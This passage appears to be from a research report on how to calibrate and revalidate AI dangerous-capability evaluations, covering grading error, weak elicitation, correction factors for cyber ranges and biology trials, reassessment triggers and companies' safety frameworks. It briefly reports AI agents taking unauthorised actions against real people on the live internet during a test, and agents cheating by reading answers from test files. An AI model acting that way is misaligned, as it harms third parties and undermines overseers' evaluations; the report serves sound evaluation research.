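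Weak elicitation biases results in a clearer direction, because it makes success less likely. In the laboratory trial, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but more use may not help without more skill, and the trial didn't test better training. The institute likewise says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompts. Sol's failures show only that it didn't succeed under the conditions tested, so they are weaker evidence than Astra's successes.

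Errors in grading matter most when success is rare. If *p* is the true success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the grader misses, and *f* the share of failures that the grader passes, then

observed rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *m* is 10 percent and *f* is 2 percent, a true rate of 50 percent gives an observed rate of 46 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1 percent gives an observed rate of 2.9 percent, and most of the apparent successes are false.

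Even an exact grader can apply the wrong standard. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the laboratory trial ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. Participants had received too little material to make the original mark realistic, and the new one matched what the staff could achieve. The change was sensible, and its timing guarded against favouring either group. But the observed success rates depend on that choice as well as on human ability.

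If an agent cheats, for example by finding the answer in the test's files instead of carrying out the attack, its success doesn't show the capability being tested. Evaluators can usually recognise cheating by comparing the run with the planned route. Zero Energy had no planned route, so they have to ask whether a real attacker could have done the same thing to a real target. By that standard, using the accidental opening isn't cheating, though it does change what the run measured.

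Agents may also act outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Evaluators can't treat such a run as an ordinary attempt, whether or not it solved the challenge.

Preventing such behaviour can make the full run less realistic. The institute had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. The models on Zero Energy had no internet access. That was the right choice for safety, but it may have put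 the models at a disadvantage, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

A full run can also accurately measure a model that no longer matters much. The laboratory sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received some of these as they were released, one four days before the end, so the AI group's result reflects a changing mixture of models.

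### When the prediction should not give way

These faults don't make full runs useless as a standard, because a faulty standard can still correct a worse estimate. METR's post suggests treating the results of randomised trials as perhaps "first among equals", with benchmarks and other evidence still counting. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use on each new model. The plan relies on companies being able to tighten safeguards if a later trial shows a problem, which they can't do once they have released a model's weights for anyone to download.

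How far an imperfect standard helps depends on the size of its bias. The gap between a prediction and the real success rate has two parts:

ln(predicted / real) = ln(predicted / observed) + ln(observed / real)

The first part is the residual. The second is the bias of the full run, which evaluators usually leave out, in effect assuming it is zero.

In the invented four-stage example, the prediction was 25.2 percent and the observed rate was 10 percent. If poor elicitation had halved the success rate in the full runs, the real rate would be 20 percent and the prediction only slightly too high. If it had cut the success rate to a third, the real rate would be 30 percent. The prediction would then be slightly too low, and lowering it to 10 percent would make it much worse. Lowering the prediction at all is right only if the full runs understate the real rate by less than a factor of about 2.5,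 the ratio of the prediction to the observed rate.

Evaluators don't need to know the bias exactly. If 10 percent of full runs succeed, and evaluators are confident that this is between half the real rate and all of it, the real rate is between 10 and 20 percent, before allowing for chance variation. As with an uncertain correction factor, that range is precise enough if the company's threshold lies outside it.

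Some biases cancel when evaluators compare two groups, but the bias from a missing step cancels only if AI doesn't help with that step. Suppose only 20 percent of people could obtain the materials that the laboratory trial supplied, with or without AI. Both groups' success rates would fall to a fifth of their trial values, and the risk ratio would stay at 0.79. But if AI raised that share to 30 percent in the group that used it, the ratio would become 1.18. Comparisons between two models need the same caution, because a model that is good inside networks but bad at getting into them could look better than its rival on Zero Energy.

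### How to audit the standard

Before relying on a full run, evaluators should try it with someone who ought to succeed. If an expert with plenty of time can't complete a simulated attack or a laboratory task, a model's failure at it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Before the laboratory trial began, staff could have tried the virus task under the participants' exact conditions, which might have shown that the pass mark was too high.

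They should also try the run with something that ought to fail, such as a much weaker model. A success would suggest that the answer leaked or that the target is far too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy partly serve as this check. If its runs had the same setup error, the accidental opening did not by itself make the task easy for every model, though the Astra models could still have needed it to succeed.

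The most direct way to measure a suspected bias is to fix it in some of the runs. The institute plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold. If a model succeeds in two of ten runs from outside and in all ten from the foothold, evaluators can roughly estimate how much the setup error helped. They can study elicitation the same way, by giving some runs a larger budget or some participants better training. If success keeps rising with each improvement, the original rate underestimated the model's full ability.

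Grading needs a separate check. A second grader who doesn't know the first result should review every success and a random sample of failures. Evaluators can then estimate *m* and *f* and correct the observed rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

With *f* at 2 percent and *m* at 10 percent, an observed rate of 10 percent is corrected to 9.1 percent. When success is rare, the correction needs a very precise value of *f*. An observed rate of 2.9 percent could mean a true rate of 3.2 percent if *f* is zero, or 1 percent if *f* is 2 percent. Checking each success by hand is then better, and it takes little time because there are so few.

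Such checks can change a result substantially. In the laboratory trial, two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Component tests can also help with the audit. If a model passes every stage from states it produced itself, with the same tools and budget, but fails every full run, evaluators should check the full run for faults before lowering the prediction. Frozen software or an incorrect time limit would produce the same pattern as a real difficulty in combining the stages.

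## How soon a calibration expires when models change

Even if an audit shows that a set of full runs was fair, those runs measured one model with one set of tools, and companies replace both within months. Evaluators who reuse a correction factor for the next model have to assume that the component-based prediction will be off by the same proportion, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Why a correction can fail on the next model

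In the invented four-stage example, the battery predicted 25.2 percent, 10 percent of full runs succeeded, and the correction factor was 0.4. Suppose the whole gap came from integration losses (failures caused by doing the steps together), which cut the model's success rate at each stage by about a fifth. After four stages, the success rate would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the prediction. A new model that checks its earlier work more carefully might lose only a tenth at each stage, which would leave 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The old correction factor would then be much too low, even if the new model's component scores were the same.

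The error grows with the length of the pathway. Over ten stages, the same improvement would raise the correction factor from 0.11 to 0.35, so corrections for longer pathways are likely to expire sooner.

The extra failures that arise when steps are combined may well fall faster than errors on single steps. Customers want agents that finish long jobs, so companies have a strong reason to train models to keep track of their work and repair their mistakes. Scores on tests that start from a clean checkpoint barely reflect either skill.

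Component tests also become uninformative once models pass them nearly every time. A model that passes a test 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 86 percent. That uncertainty matters little if the pathway requires the skill only once, but if it requires the skill ten times, the chance of succeeding every time could be anywhere from 22 to 100 percent. The next model can't score higher than 20 out of 20, so any further improvement will appear only in full runs.

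If the earlier model never succeeded, its correction factor is zero, which makes every later prediction that uses it zero too. For example, a correction based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range would have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would fail, but Astra succeeded in every completed run.

### Two successive models on the same tests

Irregular gave Sol and Astra the same short tasks and long scenarios. Each short task covers one well-defined skill. The scenarios come from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model has to choose among several routes, deal with simulated employees and monitoring tools, and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. The table gives average success rates in percent.

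| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's rate divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks (short tasks) | 94 | 100 | 1.06 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (short tasks) | 85 | 100 | 1.18 |
| Evasion (short tasks) | 51 | 52 | 1.02 |
| Long scenarios | 27 | 59 | 2.19 |

Success on the long scenarios more than doubled, while no group of short tasks rose by more than 15 points. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

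The three groups of short tasks aren't the stages of the scenarios, so multiplying their success rates doesn't give a proper component-based prediction, though an evaluator with nothing better might try it. For Sol, the product is 41 percent and the correction factor is 0.66. Applying that factor to Astra's product of 52 percent gives a prediction of 34 percent, well below the 59 percent that Irregular observed.

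Astra may have become better at combining steps, but repeated use of the same skills could also explain the rise. Sol's success rates on the first two groups multiply to 80 percent. If a scenario required both skills three times, Sol would succeed 51 percent of the time, and if it required them four times, 41 percent. Astra would succeed every time. Its success rate would be 2.0 times Sol's in the first case and 2.5 times in the second, and the actual ratio was 2.2. A prediction that counted the repetitions correctly might therefore have needed no new correction. Stage-by-stage records of the scenarios could show which explanation is right. Irregular published averages without the number of runs, so it is also hard to say how much of the rise was luck.

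If a model passes tests of single tasks but can't combine the tasks, its scores make it look more dangerous than it is. So for any one model, such tests seem to overestimate risk, although Irregular argues that they underestimate it because they hide failures to combine tasks. The danger of underestimating comes with the next model, which may have learned to combine the tasks while its scores on single tasks have hardly changed.

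The improvement was also uneven. On Irregular's easy challenges with real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 63 percent of the time and Sol 14 percent, a ratio of 4.5. Astra succeeded on 30 percent of the medium challenges and Sol on 15 percent, and on the hard ones the rates were 39 and 17 percent. An evaluator who multiplied Sol's medium rate by the ratio from the easy challenges would have expected Astra to solve about two thirds of the medium ones, more than twice the actual 30 percent.

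### When the tools change as well

An earlier result from RAND, an American research organisation, expired faster than most evaluators might expect. RAND had given people a series of hacking exercises, with or without help from the leading models of August 2025, used as chatbots. AI assistance made no statistically significant difference. Even with AI and eight hours to work, novices and technically skilled participants alike almost never solved the harder exercises.

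RAND then tried the same exercises with Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run commands by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every exercise in under an hour each. Computing for all the exercises together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

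A risk estimate based on the first study would have been badly out of date by April 2026, about eight months after the models in that study were current. But the newer models could also act on their own instead of giving advice, and people no longer did most of the work, so the retest can't show how much the models themselves had improved. Running the August 2025 models in the same agent program would help separate the effects of these changes, and would cost very little at these prices. Giving people the newer models as chatbots would complete the comparison, but would require recruiting participants again.

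Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers might do this too. In a validation run, however, the later model then starts from an unplanned checkpoint instead of the beginning, which makes it look more capable than it is. Evaluators who compare generations of models on one range should rebuild the target before every run.

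The retest showed that RAND's exercises can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though they acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. A correction measured on the old exercises would not apply to the new ones, even for the same model.

### What ten new runs can reveal

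Suppose a new model in the four-stage example has stage success rates of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 67 percent, and the old correction factor of 0.4 lowers the prediction to about 27 percent. The evaluators make ten full runs and see seven successes. If the true rate were 27 percent, the chance of seven or more successes would be only about 0.5 percent.

The old correction has failed as a prediction, but the evaluators can't conclude that the new model is better at combining steps. The factor of 0.4 may have been too low from the start, because it came from only two successes in 20 runs. If the evaluators allow for that uncertainty by treating every success rate for the old model as equally likely before those 20 runs, the chance of seven or more successes rises to about 13 percent.

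The evaluators applied the correction to the success rate, but they could have applied it to the odds of success instead. Both methods give 10 percent for the old model. For the new model, the odds method predicts 40 percent instead of 27, which would put the chance of seven or more successes between 5 and 6 percent. No experiment has yet shown which method transfers better between models, so evaluators should choose one before the runs.

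Ten runs are much more likely to reveal a large break than a modest one. The table uses a predicted rate of 27 percent. The alarm level is the smallest number of successes that ten runs would have less than a 5 percent chance of reaching if the prediction were right. The last two columns give the chance of reaching that level if the true correction factor is 0.6 or 1.0.

| Full runs | Alarm level | Chance of alarm if the true rate is 40% (factor 0.6) | Chance of alarm if the true rate is 67% (factor 1.0) |
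|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 successes | 9% | 47% |
| 10 | 6 successes | 17% | 79% |
| 20 | 10 successes | 24% | 97% |
| 40 | 16 successes | 56% | over 99% |

If combining the components no longer lowers the success rate at all, ten runs will detect the change about four times out of five. But they will miss it five times out of six if the true rate is 40 percent, which is 1.5 times the predicted rate. Evaluators who see no alarm should therefore report that they found no large change, not that the correction still holds.

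They should also avoid simply combining the old and new runs. Together, the two models had nine successes in 30 runs, where the uncorrected predictions implied about 11.7. The shared factor would be 0.77, nearly double the old model's factor and well below the new model's 1.04.

### Rules for deciding when to repeat the runs

A recalibration trigger is a change in the model, the tools or the results that calls for new validation runs. Each kind of trigger misses some cases where new runs are needed.

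A calendar rule is easy for outsiders to check, and it eventually catches slow changes that no single event would reveal. Its main weakness is delay. If a correction is equally likely to fail at any point in a six-month interval, evaluators will keep using it for an average of three months after it fails, and a strong new model could be released and replaced in that time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it, so it counts improved algorithms as well as larger training runs. Anthropic had no comparable measure for gains from fine-tuning, prompting and agent software, so it added a second trigger that required an assessment once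 six months of these gains had accumulated. Neither trigger measured whether a model had become better at combining steps.

Testing at each release gives new evidence to the people who decide whether to release the model. This rule would have required new runs on Astra. It would not have covered an older model that became more capable because someone put it into a better agent program. It also lets companies avoid tests by calling a large change a minor update.

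Component scores are the easiest trigger for new full runs because evaluators measure them anyway. In Irregular's data, a rule requiring full runs whenever a group's score moved by ten points would have worked once, because success at finding and exploiting flaws rose by 15 points. The rule would probably work less well for Astra's successor, since only evasion still has room to rise. Evaluators should also treat a score close to 100 percent as a trigger, because they then need a harder component test and new full runs to calibrate it.

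A rule based on tools and elicitation would have caught the change in RAND's exercises. But companies update agent software constantly, so it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Evaluators can rerun a few component tests with each important new tool, and make full runs if the scores rise clearly or if the tool lets the agent work several times longer. That increase in working time should be enough by itself to justify full runs, because some tools help mainly with long tasks and barely change component scores.

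### What current policies require

Companies' existing rules about when to reassess a model are meant to manage risk in general, not to keep a calibration current. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and still describes the older policy as the foundation of its approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

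Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

| Policy | When the company reassesses | What it does |
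|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | For deployments that might reach a new capability threshold. Examples are each new frontier model for outside release, an agent system that substantially advances the frontier (even if only for internal use), a major change such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing weights, and an update with unexpectedly large gains | Automated tests, with deep dives if the Safety Advisory Group recommends them |
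| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | When it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. Every six months it also decides whether to update its report on its most capable models | A risk assessment before it updates the report. It may also run lighter tests after an updated release or a suspected change in risk |
| Anthropic | Every three to six months, on releasing a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed for the relevant risks, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A Risk Report on the regular schedule, or a separate analysis of the one model |
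| Google | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and for later versions if large capability gains could undermine its grounds for accepting the risks | "Early warning evaluations" of specific threats, with further analysis as appropriate |
| European Commission, code of practice | Before a model goes on the market and under certain conditions afterwards. Lighter checks follow triggers that the company defines, for example by time, training compute, user access or computing power in use | A full risk assessment. The lighter checks can be automated |

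None of the three companies' rules makes a full run a standard part of reassessment. OpenAI's deep dives need not include one, and Anthropic must report capability evaluations but can choose which kinds. Google tries to give models good tools and enough computing power, which should make its evaluations more realistic, but it doesn't require a model to complete the whole pathway. In the European code, a "full" assessment means identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they aren't, rather than doing a full run.

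OpenAI can also skip a six-monthly update to the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. The exception for an upcoming model avoids duplicate work, but nobody would then check whether newer tools had made the older model more capable, even if customers kept using it.

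Google sets "alert thresholds" below the critical capability level, so that a model should trigger an alert before one of its successors can reach that level untested. If progress speeds up, Google may lower these thresholds or test more often. Evaluators could likewise add a margin to a corrected prediction to cover the improvement they expect before the next validation runs.

However, Google decides whether a later version has changed enough to need a new assessment by looking at features such as the version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run short versions of its early warning evaluations. A version that had improved mainly at combining steps could score almost the same on these tests, and so never get the new assessment that would reveal the improvement.

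The policies also change quickly. The current version of Anthropic's policy replaces the fourfold compute trigger with the company's judgement of what is "significantly more capable". This is more flexible and can take account of tools and integration, but outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic should have done a new analysis.

### A schedule for new validation runs

A better arrangement would combine several triggers with some checks that take place even when nothing has triggered them. The schedule below is for a pathway with a reliable cyber range, where ten more runs are affordable. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

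| Occasion | Full runs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every major model, before release | 10 | Expose a large break in the correction |
| After a trigger | 40 | Measure a new correction |
| One minor update in five, chosen at random | 10 | Find changes that the triggers missed |
| Every six months, on the strongest released model with the best current tools | 10 | Find gains from tools since release |

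Before each set, evaluators should write down the component-based prediction, the corrected prediction and the alarm level. They should move to the larger set if the number of successes reaches the alarm level, if a component score passes 95 percent, or if new tools clearly raise component scores or greatly extend how long the agent can work. They should also do so if an outside group reports much higher success.

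The 40 runs should all be new. Evaluators ordered them because the first ten produced unusually many successes, so including those ten would tend to make the new correction too high. If 27 of the 40 runs succeed, the estimated success rate is 67.5 percent, give or take about 15 points. That is precise enough to replace a correction factor of 0.4, but not to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

With an alarm level of six successes in ten, a correct prediction of 27 percent still produces a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. A group that tests five pathways on four major models a year would make 20 such checks and have about a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm would lead to 40 unnecessary runs, which is much less serious than missing a large increase in capability.

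If a modest break raises the correction factor to 0.6 and it stays there, ten runs on any one model probably won't reveal the change, but pooling the runs from four models gives roughly the power shown in the 40-run row of the earlier table. Evaluators should therefore keep a running comparison of predicted and observed successes across models instead of judging each model separately.

### Cost and delay

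Suppose a company releases four major models and ten minor updates in a year, and one trigger occurs. The schedule would require about 120 full runs for each pathway. At an assumed $200 of computing per run, that is $24,000 per pathway, which is trivial for a leading AI company. It is harder to find skilled staff to check successes, read the records and rebuild the range when models start to solve it every time.

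Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent deadlines can also make tests worse. Its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2024 review, which followed evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic considered the evaluations better for the delay, because staff had used the time to improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. If evaluators rush their end-to-end runs, they may get a success rate that is too low and use it to adjust a prediction that was more accurate.

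This is a good argument against short fixed intervals, but a weaker one against ten runs at each major release. Evaluators can prepare the agent software between releases and do the runs in parallel. Even runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy would then take days rather than months. The larger set would add more time, and a company facing a competitor's release might be tempted to dismiss the alarm as luck. Agreeing on the alarm level beforehand makes the alarm harder to dismiss.

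The company can tighten a model's controls before it finishes the assessment, as OpenAI did with Astra. But if the alarm is false, stricter safeguards could lead the company to block legitimate users.

Evaluators would also learn little from more runs on a range that every recent model has solved. The staff time would be better spent building a harder range, perhaps with the active defenders that RAND recommends. Until that range is ready, evaluators should assume that new models can complete the old pathway and stop applying a correction below 1 to it.

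The objection about cost and delay is much stronger in biology. The laboratory trial with novices was too slow and expensive for a company to repeat for every major model, let alone for a random sample of minor updates. By the time such a trial ends, its correction may already be out of date. Evaluators can still test some safe sequences of steps more often. Between trials, though, they should widen the uncertainty range around the old correction with each new generation of models, and companies should base safeguards on the upper end of that range.
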